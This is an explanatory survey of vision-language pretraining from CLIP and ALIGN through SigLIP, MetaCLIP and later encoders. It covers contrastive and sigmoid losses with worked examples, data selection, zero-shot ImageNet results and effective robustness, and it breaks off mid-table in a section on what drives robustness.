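# Vision-language pretraining from CLIP and ALIGN to BLIP-2, CoCa and Florence-2: how language became the interface for transfer

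## From fixed label sets to learning from captions

Vision-language pretraining trains neural networks on images and accompanying text, usually captions or descriptions from web pages, so that one network can later be used for many visual tasks. It developed as an alternative to the dominant computer vision method of the 2010s, in which people sorted images into a fixed list of categories and a network learned to reproduce the sorting. Between 2021 and 2023, models including OpenAI's CLIP, Google's ALIGN and CoCa, Salesforce's BLIP-2 and Microsoft's Florence-2 moved the field from category lists to words. Depending on the model, users can type the name of a new category, request a caption or ask a question about a picture, often without first collecting labelled examples.

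### Why a classifier cannot name a new class

The standard dataset of the older method is ImageNet. Its most used version has 1,000 categories and 1.28 million training images, each with one label from human annotators. A classifier for it has two parts. An image encoder turns a picture x into an embedding f(x), a vector that stands for the picture. A final layer then holds one weight vector wₖ for each category k, and a function called the softmax converts the match between the embedding and each weight vector into a probability:

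p(k | x) = exp(wₖ · f(x)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · f(x))

Training minimises the cross-entropy, −log p(y | x), where y is the correct category. This loss is close to zero when the network assigns y a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The sum in the formula runs over only the 1,000 categories, and the probabilities add up to one, so a picture of anything else is still assigned to one of them. The network represents categories as positions in a list, without their names, so typing in the name of a new category doesn't help. Someone has to add a weight vector and find labelled pictures to fit it. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) identify this static softmax as a severe limit on flexibility, even for models with 18,291 classes. The list may also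 affect what the encoder learns. ImageNet has a single label for all traffic and street signs, which, they suggest, could encourage a network to discard the differences between signs.

Researchers accepted the fixed list of labels because they could reuse the encoder. After pretraining, the large first round of training, they dropped the final layer and kept the encoder for new tasks. Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder's weights on examples from the new task, while a linear probe keeps those weights fixed and trains only a new linear layer on top. Fine-tuning is usually more accurate, but as Radford and colleagues point out, it can also hide failures of pretraining by correcting them.

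Zero-shot transfer uses no training examples from the target dataset. The term used to mean recognising categories absent from training, but *CoCa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) states the newer convention, under which pretraining may include relevant labelled data as long as the transfer step uses none. A zero-shot score therefore shows that nobody fitted the model to the target dataset's examples, but the model may still have seen the same categories during pretraining.

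### Tokens, attention and similarity

Text enters a network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own embedding. Images can also be turned into tokens. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, describes the common method, which is to cut the image into patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels and project each patch to a vector.

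The network that processes such sequences is usually a transformer, a stack of layers built around an operation called attention. In *LXMERT*, Tan and Bansal (2019) define an attention layer as one that takes a query vector and a set of context vectors, scores how well each context vector matches the query, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted sum of the context vectors. In self-attention, the query belongs to the same sequence as the context, so each word of a caption draws on the other words. In cross-attention, the query comes from a different sequence, so a word in a question, for example, can draw on the parts of a picture.

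An autoregressive language model uses a transformer to predict each token from those before it. It is trained with the same cross-entropy loss as a classifier, with the vocabulary as the list of categories. Yu and colleagues observe that classification is a special case of captioning in which the vocabulary is the set of label names. But a captioning model can name far more things than a classifier with fixed labels, because it can combine word pieces into names that are not on any predefined list.

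A model can compare a picture with a whole sentence by reducing the picture to one vector, u, and the sentence to another, v, and taking their cosine similarity, u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). This equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### The standard tests

On ImageNet the usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the model's highest-ranked category is correct.

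In image-text retrieval, a model must find the picture that matches a caption, or the caption that matches a picture. Recall at 1 is the percentage of queries for which the model ranks the right item first. The usual datasets are Flickr30K and COCO, a set of everyday photographs with about five human-written captions each. Guessing at random among the 5,000 COCO test pictures finds the right one 0.02% of the time.

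COCO is also a captioning test. Its main metric, CIDEr, measures how many short word sequences a generated caption shares with the human ones, giving rarer sequences more weight. Good systems score above 100, since CIDEr is not a percentage. NoCaps applies the same metric to photographs containing many objects that COCO's captions don't cover. Scores on both warrant some caution. Desai and Johnson (2020) note in *VirTex* that captioning metrics correlate only weakly with human judgement and that models already outscored people on COCO.

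VQAv2 consists of questions about COCO photographs, with ten human answers to each question. An answer earns full credit if at least three people gave it. Systems can answer many of the questions without seeing the image. A blind control, which is the same test without the image, measures how much of a score doesn't depend on vision. Tan and Bansal report 72.5% for their model and 44.3% for a system that receives only the question. On yes-or-no questions, the question-only system scores 66.8%.

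### Captions as a source of supervision

Radford and colleagues trace the idea of learning about pictures from the words around them to a 1999 system that predicted the nouns and adjectives in documents paired with images. Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues applied it to deep networks and a large dataset in *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data* (2015). They took about 99 million photographs from Flickr, reduced the titles, captions and hashtags to an unordered bag of common words, and trained a network to predict those words with a softmax, without any labels made for the purpose.

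They then fitted linear classifiers on the frozen features. On Pascal VOC, a test with 20 kinds of everyday object, the features of AlexNet, an early deep network, scored 62.4 after training on Flickr and 59.8 after training on ImageNet. But with GoogLeNet, a stronger design, training on ImageNet scored higher, by 77.1 to 73.2, and on a dataset of flower species the Flickr-trained AlexNet trailed the ImageNet-trained one by more than ten points. Learning good features from Flickr also took tens of millions of photographs. Raw web text could replace labels, but inefficiently, and the resulting model still used a softmax over a fixed dictionary.

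Li, Jabri and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Visual N-Grams from Web Data*, kept the dictionary but expanded it to 142,806 phrases of one to five words, so that the model could tell "city park" from "Park City". A smoothing rule estimated the probability of longer or rarer phrases from the shorter phrases inside them. This made zero-shot classification possible, which involved matching each class name of a new dataset to the phrases, scoring them all for a given picture, and picking the highest.

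On ImageNet the method reached 11.5%, against 0.1% for always guessing the most common class. It reached 35.2% on the 326 classes whose names were in its dictionary, so missing names accounted for much of the shortfall. The 11.5% somewhat overstates the method's ability, because the network started from weights trained on ImageNet's labels. The best supervised systems had reached 88.4% by the time of CLIP, which helps explain why few people pursued this approach.

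Three papers from 2020 used newer language methods and much smaller, cleaner datasets. Desai and Johnson trained an image encoder and a transformer from scratch to write the captions of 118,000 COCO pictures, both left to right and right to left, and then discarded the transformer. Linear classifiers on the remaining encoder scored 88.7 on Pascal VOC, against 87.6 for an encoder trained on all of ImageNet, which has about ten times as many pictures. They argue that a caption carries more information than a label because it mentions several objects, their attributes and their relations. An ablation supports this. The features got worse when the model was trained to predict an unordered bag of words instead of writing captions, so sentence structure helped. Collecting five captions per picture also took less time than collecting category labels for the same images, at an estimated 6,500 worker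 hours compared with 11,100.

*Learning Visual Representations with Caption Annotations* (Sariyildiz, Perez and Larlus, 2020) introduced ICMLM, which hides one word of a caption and trains a network to recover it from the image and the remaining words. A frozen language model, BERT, processes the text. The remaining words are often enough to guess the missing one, so the network can do well without learning much from the image, a problem that recurs throughout this literature. To address it, one variant of ICMLM uses the text only to locate the relevant part of the image and predicts the word from visual features.

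Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, dropped word prediction altogether. Their method, ConVIRT, learned from X-rays and the reports that radiologists write about them, about 217,000 pairs for the chest and 48,000 for bones. Take a batch of N pairs with image embeddings v and text embeddings u. The loss for image i is

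−log [ exp(cos(vᵢ, uᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(vᵢ, uₖ)/τ) ]

where cos is the cosine similarity and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss separates close matches from distant ones. A mirror-image term starts from the text and looks for the right image. This is the cross-entropy of the ImageNet classifier with one substitution: the N texts in the batch take the place of the 1,000 categories, and the list changes with every batch. On four medical classification tasks, ConVIRT matched or beat an ImageNet-initialised network while using a tenth of the labelled data. CLIP is a simplified version of it, trained on 400 million pairs.

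### Fusion models and their output heads

A separate line of work aimed at tasks that need picture and text together, such as answering questions about an image. In Tan and Bansal's LXMERT, a typical example, a pretrained, frozen object detector finds 36 objects in each picture and supplies a feature vector and a position for each. Transformers with self-attention and cross-attention then combine these with the words of a sentence. *UNITER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) instead puts regions and words through a single transformer. Both models were pretrained partly by predicting hidden words or regions and by judging whether a sentence belongs to a picture. Tan and Bansal met the same difficulty as ICMLM when they started from BERT's weights, which harmed pretraining because BERT already predicted words fairly well without the image.

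These models set the records of their day, but they relied on fixed lists for both input and output. The input list was the object detector's set of labels. In *VinVL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a larger detector, with 1,848 object classes and 524 attributes, and raised the VQA score from 73.4% to 76.1%. They attributed 95% of the improvement to the new visual features. Captions had no influence on those features, because the detector stayed frozen while the rest of the model learned from text.

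Every task needed a new output head, and Chen and colleagues fine-tuned UNITER separately for each one. Retrieval became a ranking score, and locating an object became a choice among proposed regions. Questions were free text, but answering them became classification over a set of known answers. LXMERT's pretraining, for example, used a table of 9,500 answers that covered roughly 90% of the questions in its data. The model could not give a correct answer that was missing from the table, just as an ImageNet classifier could not predict a category outside its 1,000 labels.

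### The text-to-text model and the four jobs of text

Language models could already handle many tasks without task-specific output heads. Google's T5 (2019) uses the same format for translation, summarisation and classification. Its input is a string that begins with a few words naming the task, and its output is also a string, so even a category label is produced as a word. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) did many tasks from a description or a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Radford and colleagues credit this shared text interface with removing the need for specialised output heads, and ask whether pretraining on web text could bring a similar breakthrough to vision.

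Text can do four different jobs in a vision system. It can supply the training signal, as it did for every caption-trained model from Joulin's onwards. It can name the classes, although before 2021 visual n-grams was the only method to use text this way on standard image classification datasets with a generically pretrained model. It can be the output, as in captioning, although VirTex discarded the part that wrote the captions. It can also state the task, although users of the fusion models could change only the question, not the kind of answer. CLIP and ALIGN used text for the training signal and the class names. Caption generators such as CoCa also produced text as output, and models built around large language models, such as BLIP-2, let users state the task in a written prompt.

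## CLIP and ALIGN: matching images with captions (2021)

In early 2021 two groups trained models on web images using the contrastive loss that ConVIRT had used on X-rays. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, selected to cover as many concepts as possible. Google trained ALIGN on 1.8 billion pairs with very little selection (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*). Both models can match images with captions, but they can't write captions or follow instructions.

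### The contrastive loss, step by step

CLIP is a dual encoder. For each batch of N image-text pairs, training goes through four steps:

1. An image encoder turns each picture into a feature vector, and a text encoder does the same for each caption.
2. Two learned matrices, one per encoder, project these features into a shared space, and a normalisation step rescales every vector to length 1.
3. The dot product of every image vector with every text vector fills an N by N matrix of cosine similarities. The N true pairs lie on the diagonal, and the other N² − N entries are mismatches.
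4. A softmax turns each row into probabilities over the captions and each column into probabilities over the images. The loss is the average cross-entropy of picking the diagonal entry.

If sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i and caption j, the loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first term compares image i with every caption in the batch, and the second compares caption i with every image, so the loss is symmetric. The temperature τ divides the similarities before they enter the softmax. Its inverse, 1/τ, is the logit scale (the inputs to a softmax are usually called logits).

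A batch of three pairs is enough to show the arithmetic:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 | Caption 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Image 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Image 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

At a temperature of 0.07, the first row becomes 4.29, 3.57 and 2.86. The exponentials are about 72.7, 35.6 and 17.4, so the true caption gets a probability of 72.7 / 125.6, or 0.58, and the loss is −log 0.58 = 0.55. Every row and column contains the same three values, so 0.55 is also the loss for the whole batch. At a logit scale of 100, the same embeddings give the true caption a probability of 0.993, and the loss drops to 0.007.

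A high scale penalizes mistakes heavily. If the true caption scored 0.25 and a wrong one 0.30, the loss would be 1.26 at a scale of about 14 (τ = 0.07) and 5.0 at a scale of 100. The scale also matters because cosine similarities can't go above 1 or below −1. Without any scaling (τ = 1), the true caption in the example gets a probability of 0.35, barely better than a random guess among three.

Training raises the similarity of each true pair and lowers that of the other pairs in proportion to their probabilities. At a temperature of 0.07, caption 2 has a probability of 0.28 for image 1 and caption 3 has 0.14, so the gradient lowering caption 2's similarity is twice as large. The model therefore learns mostly from the incorrect captions most similar to the image.

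Radford and colleagues made CLIP's temperature a trainable parameter. It started at 0.07, and they capped the logit scale at 100 because training became unstable above that. Jia and colleagues also made ALIGN's temperature trainable, and it settled at about 1/64 in a smaller test version. Fixing it at 1/64 worked just as well, but fixing it at 1/32 reduced how often the model found the right COCO caption from 52.2% to 39.6%.

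OpenAI tried two kinds of image encoder: ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and Vision Transformers (ViTs), which apply a transformer to image patches. The best was ViT-L/14, a large ViT that uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, with a final round of training at higher resolution. The text encoder is a 12-layer transformer that takes at most 76 tokens, and its output at the end-of-text marker represents the whole caption.

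Most of the other changes from ConVIRT were simplifications. Overfitting was unlikely with 400 million pairs, so OpenAI trained both encoders from scratch, replaced ConVIRT's non-linear projection with a linear one, and altered the images only by random cropping.

### Why OpenAI chose matching over captioning

OpenAI first tried a captioning model that, like VirTex, trained an image encoder and a transformer together to write each picture's caption. The transformer used twice as much compute as the image encoder, but the system learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only the caption's unordered words (a "bag of words"). Radford and colleagues then kept the bag-of-words text but trained the model to match images with captions instead of predicting the words. This made learning another four times faster, or about twelve times faster than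 with captioning.

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the CLIP paper, explains that captioning is a hard training task because the text beside a web image varies so much. A photograph of a dog might come with the breed, the dog's name or a joke. A captioning model is penalized for every word it fails to predict, while a matching model only has to pick the right text from those in the batch.

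The result seems to conflict with the VirTex ablation, in which predicting full captions produced better image features than predicting a bag of words. But VirTex used clean, human-written COCO captions and tested the features with linear classifiers, whereas OpenAI used web text and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, which suits a model trained to compare images with short texts. Results from the captioning model CapPa later challenged OpenAI's finding.

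### 400 million pairs and a batch of 32,768

The existing datasets were too small for this plan. COCO has roughly 100,000 training photographs. YFCC100M has 100 million photographs from Flickr, but many of their titles are file names produced by cameras. Radford and colleagues kept only the images with real English titles or descriptions, which left 15 million.

OpenAI therefore built a new dataset of image-text pairs whose text contained at least one of 500,000 search queries. The queries included every word that appears at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, two-word phrases whose words occur together unusually often, the titles of popular Wikipedia articles, and any missing entries from WordNet, a database of English concepts. OpenAI collected at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each query so that common words wouldn't crowd out rare ones.

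ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, so the queries used to collect CLIP's training data covered the names of ImageNet's classes. CLIP's zero-shot score on ImageNet therefore doesn't measure how well it recognizes unfamiliar kinds of objects.

Each batch had 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,767 wrong captions, which makes the task much harder than the three-pair example suggests. If the true caption scored 0.30 and all the others 0.20, its probability would be about 0.0001 at a temperature of 0.07 and 0.40 at a temperature of 0.01 (a logit scale of 100). The model went through the dataset 32 times, or 12.8 billion pairs.

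### How class names become a classifier

Where an ordinary classifier learns its weight vectors from labelled pictures, CLIP produces them from text. A user puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." and runs it through the text encoder, which gives a vector uₖ for class k. For a picture with embedding v, the probability of class k is

p(k | picture) = exp(v · uₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(v · uⱼ / τ)

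CLIP's zero-shot classifier is the softmax classifier of the ImageNet era with text embeddings as the weights. A user can add a class by typing its name. The text encoder only has to run once per class, because the program can store the vectors and reuse them for every image. Radford and colleagues point out that each training batch is also a classification problem of this form, with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

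The wording matters because a class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and "boxer" in a dataset of pets is a breed of dog. Captions are also rarely single words, so a sentence is closer to the training text. On ImageNet, the prompt "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the class name alone. Adding "a type of pet" helped on the pet dataset, and putting quotation marks around the characters helped with text recognition.

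OpenAI also averaged the embeddings of many prompts for each class, including versions that describe the object as big or small. Averaging 80 prompts added another 3.5 points on ImageNet. Classification is no slower, because each class still has a single vector. Across 36 datasets, the two techniques together added almost 5 points, about as much as using four times the compute.

With these prompts, CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. Visual n-grams had reached 11.5% four years earlier. Much of the improvement came from scale, since CLIP probably used over 1,000 times as much training compute. For a closer comparison, Radford and colleagues trained a small CLIP on the Flickr data used for visual n-grams, and it matched the older result within one day on a single GPU. The ImageNet score doesn't measure CLIP's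 robustness to unfamiliar image styles, which is strong, or its ability to recognise how objects relate to each other, which is weak.

In *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-Shot Transfer in CLIP*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) partly explain why learning to match pictures with individual captions also teaches a model to sort pictures into categories. They assume that a picture and its caption share a hidden topic, such as "stop sign", and have nothing else in common, and that some pair of encoders can separate the topics by a clear margin. They then prove that a model close to the lowest possible contrastive loss will also do well at choosing the right caption for a picture from a set with one caption per topic. Zero-shot classification is this same task, with prompts as the captions. They find no such benefit for a squared-error loss.

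They also identify a flaw in the training signal. If a batch contains two photographs of stop signs, the loss treats each caption as wrong for the other photograph, even when it fits.

### ALIGN: more data and less selection

For ALIGN, Jia and colleagues at Google started from raw alt-text. An earlier dataset, Conceptual Captions, had cleaned such text heavily and kept about 3 million pairs. Jia and colleagues skipped most of those cleaning steps. They removed pornography, very small or elongated images, and near-duplicates of the test images. They also discarded alt-text that was shared by more than ten images (such as "1920x1080"), contained very rare words, or had fewer than 3 or more than 20 words. Captions like "file frankfurt airport skyline 2017 05 jpg" remained in the dataset.

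ALIGN uses essentially the same loss as CLIP but different encoders. Its image encoder is EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network, and its text encoder uses the BERT-Large architecture. Google trained both from scratch with batches of 16,384 pairs for 1.2 million steps, or about 20 billion pairs.

ALIGN's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet with CLIP's prompt templates was 76.4%, nearly the same as CLIP's 76.2%. The two models were about equally good at retrieving the caption for an image, but ALIGN was better at retrieving the image for a caption, with a recall at 1 on COCO of 45.6% compared with CLIP's 37.8%.

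After fine-tuning, ALIGN also beat UNITER on this task, by 59.9% to 52.9%, although UNITER's transformer can compare individual words with regions of the picture. Dual encoders are also faster because they can compute the embeddings of a whole image collection in advance. A fusion model has to process every query together with every candidate image, which Jia and colleagues describe as orders of magnitude slower.

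The near-tie on ImageNet shows that careful selection wasn't necessary to reach 76%. It doesn't show that selection is worthless, because ALIGN had 4.5 times as many pairs, different encoders and a longer training run. A smaller experiment by Jia and colleagues is more informative. They trained one model on the 3 million cleaned pairs of Conceptual Captions and others on random samples of ALIGN's data:

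| Training data | COCO image-to-text recall at 1 |
|---|---|
| 3 million cleaned pairs | 18.9% |
| 3 million noisy pairs | 8.1% |
| 6 million noisy pairs | 15.8% |
| 12 million noisy pairs | 23.8% |

Training on the cleaned data gave results more than twice as good as training on the same number of noisy pairs. Matching those results took between two and four times as many noisy pairs, but the web supplies them by the billion. A model must also be large enough to benefit much from the extra data. Going from 10% of ALIGN's data to all of it raised this score by 3.4 points for a larger model but only 0.7 for a small one.

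### SigLIP: a loss without the batch-wide sum

The denominator of each softmax probability sums over the whole batch, so the loss for each pair depends on all the others. When training runs on many chips, the chips have to exchange all their embeddings. A standard implementation also stores the full similarity matrix, which has more than a billion entries at CLIP's batch size.

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, removed the sum. Their model, Google DeepMind's SigLIP, treats each of the N² combinations as a separate yes-or-no question about whether this caption belongs to this image. The loss is

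L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ (t · sᵢⱼ + b) )

where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)) is the sigmoid function, zᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch, and the scale t and the bias b are both learned.

The bias compensates for the number of mismatches. Suppose that at the start of training all similarities are close to zero and the batch has 32,768 pairs. With b = 0, the model gives every combination a 50% chance of being a match. The mismatches then contribute about 22,700 to each image's loss and the true pair only 0.7, so the first updates mostly push images and captions apart. Zhai and colleagues start with b = −10, which puts the initial chance of a match at about 1 in 22,000, close to the true rate of 1 in 32,768. This reduces the mismatches' contribution to about 1.5 and raises the true pair's to 10. In their ablation, the bias raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.0% to 63.0%.

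Since the terms are independent, each chip can compute the loss for its own images and texts, pass the texts to its neighbour and repeat until every image has been paired with every text, so no chip has to hold the full matrix. On four chips, a base-size SigLIP fitted a batch of 4,096, compared with 2,048 for the softmax version.

Zhai and colleagues used the saved memory to test the common belief that contrastive training needs ever larger batches. They tried batches of up to one million pairs and found that accuracy levelled off at around 32,000, the size OpenAI had used. The sigmoid loss was clearly better with batches below 16,000, and the difference shrank as the batches grew. The new loss therefore mainly reduces the resources contrastive training needs and its dependence on large batches.

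SigLIP nevertheless scores much higher than CLIP, reaching 80.5% on ImageNet compared with CLIP's 75.5% when both use a large ViT and the same number of image patches. The sigmoid loss is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because softmax did nearly as well in Google's own comparisons at large batch sizes. SigLIP also trained for longer, on about 40 billion pairs, and used a private Google dataset, WebLI.

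For classification, users normally convert SigLIP's scores to probabilities with a softmax over the candidate classes (*BiCLIP*, 2026). The choice of conversion doesn't affect which class ranks first, because all classes share the same scale and bias.

### What the open datasets showed

OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not its 400 million training pairs, so other researchers had to work out what made the data good. The non-profit LAION collected hundreds of millions, and later billions, of pairs from the public web, and the OpenCLIP project trained open copies of CLIP on them. In the comparison by Zhai and colleagues, a large OpenCLIP model scored 74.0% on ImageNet, a little below CLIP's 75.5%, but did better at retrieval on COCO. A larger version with 2 billion parameters reached 80.1% on ImageNet.

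LAION had used OpenAI's CLIP to decide which image-caption pairs to keep. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this resembles distillation, in which one model learns from another. The new dataset reflects CLIP's biases, which nobody can specify exactly. OpenCLIP, trained on LAION's data, therefore reproduced CLIP's results without showing how to build such a dataset independently of CLIP.

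*DataComp* (2023) varied only the dataset. Participants choose image-text pairs from a pool of 12.8 billion drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, then use fixed code to train a model and evaluate it on 38 test sets. The best baseline trained a ViT-L/14 to 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, 3.7 points above OpenAI's model of the same design, with the same training procedure and compute. This is the clearest evidence that selection matters at the scale of a billion pairs, despite ALIGN's success with light filtering.

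*Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023) introduced Meta's MetaCLIP, which rebuilt OpenAI's data selection method from the brief description in the CLIP paper, without using a trained model as a filter. MetaCLIP first searches each alt-text for the 500,000 queries and counts the matches for each query. Only 16,000 queries, about 3%, had more than 20,000 matches, but they accounted for 94.5% of all matches and would dominate the data without a limit.

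The method then samples the pairs, keeping every pair that contains a "tail" query, which is one with fewer matches than the threshold. For a more common query, the chance of keeping a pair is the threshold divided by the number of matches, so with a threshold of 20,000, each pair matching a query with 2 million matches has a 1% chance of being kept through that query. The method samples separately for each query in a pair's text, so it keeps a photograph of a common object if the caption also mentions something rare.

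This balancing turned out to be as important as the matching. A base-size model trained on 400 million pairs from MetaCLIP reached 70.8% on ImageNet, compared with 68.3% for one trained on OpenAI's data. Data selection, which Radford and colleagues covered in a few sentences, was thus a large part of why CLIP worked.

Chuang and colleagues extended the method to more than 300 languages in *MetaCLIP 2*. Restricting a dataset to English discards over half of the available pairs, but earlier multilingual models had lost accuracy in English. ALIGN's multilingual version, for example, did slightly worse than the English one on English retrieval. *MetaCLIP 2* sets a separate threshold for each language so that tail queries make up the same share of matches in every language (6%, as in OpenAI's data). It also increases the number of training pairs so that the model sees as much English as before.

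Adding the other languages still lowered ImageNet accuracy from 79.5% to 78.8% with a ViT-L/14, the largest size OpenAI had used, but raised it from 80.4% to 81.3% with the larger ViT-H/14. The improvement required both the larger model and the longer training, since the ViT-H/14's accuracy fell to 79.5% when the total number of training pairs stayed the same.

The benefit was much larger on a test of landmarks from around the world, where the worldwide data raised accuracy from 52.8% to 65.8% with no increase in the number of pairs seen. Filtering captions by language evidently also removes pictures of particular places, a loss that barely affects ImageNet scores.

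The newest datasets replace much of the alt-text with captions written by other models. In *FineViT*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three vision-language models write new captions for web images, then trained Huawei's encoder on 1.56 billion of the resulting pairs. In *When Does Sharing Work?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) added generated captions to the training data for Alibaba's Omni-Encoder but kept short captions too, because long captions help retrieval and short ones help zero-shot classification.

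### Where zero-shot ImageNet accuracy stands

| Model | Year | Training text | Image encoder | ImageNet, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2021 | 400 million selected pairs | ViT-L/14 | 76.2% |
| ALIGN | 2021 | 1.8 billion lightly filtered pairs | EfficientNet-L2 | 76.4% |
| DataComp-1B | 2023 | Pairs selected from a pool of 12.8 billion | ViT-L/14 | 79.2% |
| MetaCLIP | 2023 | 2.5 billion balanced English pairs | ViT-H/14 | 80.5% |
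| SigLIP | 2023 | English part of WebLI | ViT, 0.4 billion parameters | 83.2% |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 2025 | Balanced pairs in over 300 languages | ViT-H/14 | 81.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 2025 | WebLI, mostly English | ViT, 1 billion parameters | 85.0% |
| FineViT | 2026 | 1.56 billion rewritten captions | ViT, 0.86 billion parameters | 84.2% |
| Omni-Encoder | 2026 | Alt-text and generated captions | ViT, 0.4 billion parameters | 83.1% |

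The strongest recent encoders in this table score between 83% and 85%. Omni-Encoder also handles video and sound, but scores one point lower than the SigLIP 2 model it started from. In the same comparison, Sun and colleagues list 81.5% for Google's Gemini-Omni-Embedding and 72.3% for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, which comes from a general vision-language model.

Progress on this test has slowed. Google's LiT had already reached 85.2% in 2022 by training a text encoder to match a frozen, pretrained image encoder. More training still helps, at least for mid-sized models. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports almost linear gains on most datasets as a large ViT trained for longer, even after 24 billion samples.

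Part of the remaining error comes from ImageNet itself, which allows only one label per picture even when several would be correct. On ReaL, a corrected set of labels for the same pictures, FineViT scores 88.7% and SigLIP 2 scores 88.5%, which reverses their order on the original labels. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs for the same classes, SigLIP 2 leads 79.8% to 75.5%. A one-point difference on the original test is weak evidence of which encoder is better.

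## What contrastive models transfer and where they fail

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on more than 30 datasets, because a single ImageNet score can't show whether learning from captions produces a generally useful model. The tasks included reading text in images, recognising actions in videos and guessing the country where a photo was taken.

### CLIP's strong and weak tasks

Zero-shot CLIP outperformed a linear classifier on 16 of 27 datasets. The classifier was trained on each dataset's own labels, using features from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

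The margins varied widely. CLIP led by more than 20 points on car models and food types, and by 14.5 points on Kinetics-700, a dataset of human action videos. Radford and colleagues suggest that it led on actions because captions contain verbs, while ImageNet's labels are nouns. But CLIP trailed by more than 10 points on flower species and aircraft variants. It was also weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in tissue, recognising German traffic signs, counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car. Task difficulty doesn't explain all of these weaknesses, since most people can count objects and recognise traffic signs without special training.

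CLIP's image features are often better than its zero-shot scores suggest, so some of the weakness comes from the classifier it builds out of class names. A linear classifier trained on those features with all the available labels scored 10 to 25 points higher than zero-shot CLIP on most datasets. On traffic signs, it beat a linear classifier trained on the best ImageNet model's features by 14.7 points. Radford and colleagues estimated that a linear classifier on CLIP's features needs a median of 5.4 labelled images per class to match zero-shot CLIP, though the number ranged from less than one to 184 across datasets.

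CLIP also did poorly on a more basic task, recognising the handwritten digits of MNIST. It scored 88%, below logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no similar images. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the poor generalisation of deep networks, and mostly avoids the problem by training on so much data that few test images are unfamiliar.

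### Effective robustness

ImageNet classifiers usually lose accuracy on new pictures of the same classes. Researchers measure this drop with shifted test sets, including ImageNetV2 (new photographs collected in the same way as the originals), ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings), ImageNet-R (paintings, patterns and other renditions) and ObjectNet (household objects in odd positions). Across seven such sets, a ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes as on the original test. The gap between original and shifted accuracy was up to 75% smaller for zero-shot CLIP models.

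A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on the shifted sets too, so a high score on sketches may reflect nothing more than a good classifier. In 2020 Taori and colleagues proposed a measure that corrects for this, called effective robustness. Researchers first fit a curve β to many ImageNet-trained models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted set from accuracy on the original one. The effective robustness of a new model f is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

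ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_original(f))

Suppose ImageNet models that score 75% on the original test typically score 63% on ImageNetV2. A model that scores 75% on the original and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 points. A model that scores 85% on the original and exactly what the trend predicts on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of zero.

Adapting CLIP to ImageNet removes most of this advantage. Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training labels, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%. Average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly, and accuracy on ImageNet-R fell by 4.7 points.

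### Data or language?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so its robustness could have come from the captions, the prompts, the loss or the images. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these factors separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

To isolate the effect of captions, they needed images with both labels and their original web text. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images. They then trained one ResNet-50 on the labels and another, as part of a CLIP model, on the text. Both fell on the same line relating accuracy on the original test data to accuracy on shifted data, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the CLIP model from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective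 robustness.

These models were so weak that a difference between them would have been hard to detect. The best caption-trained one reached 31.5% on ImageNet and only 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce robustness. Fang and colleagues took an image encoder trained on these photographs, without their captions, to match altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of photographs whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class.

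| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
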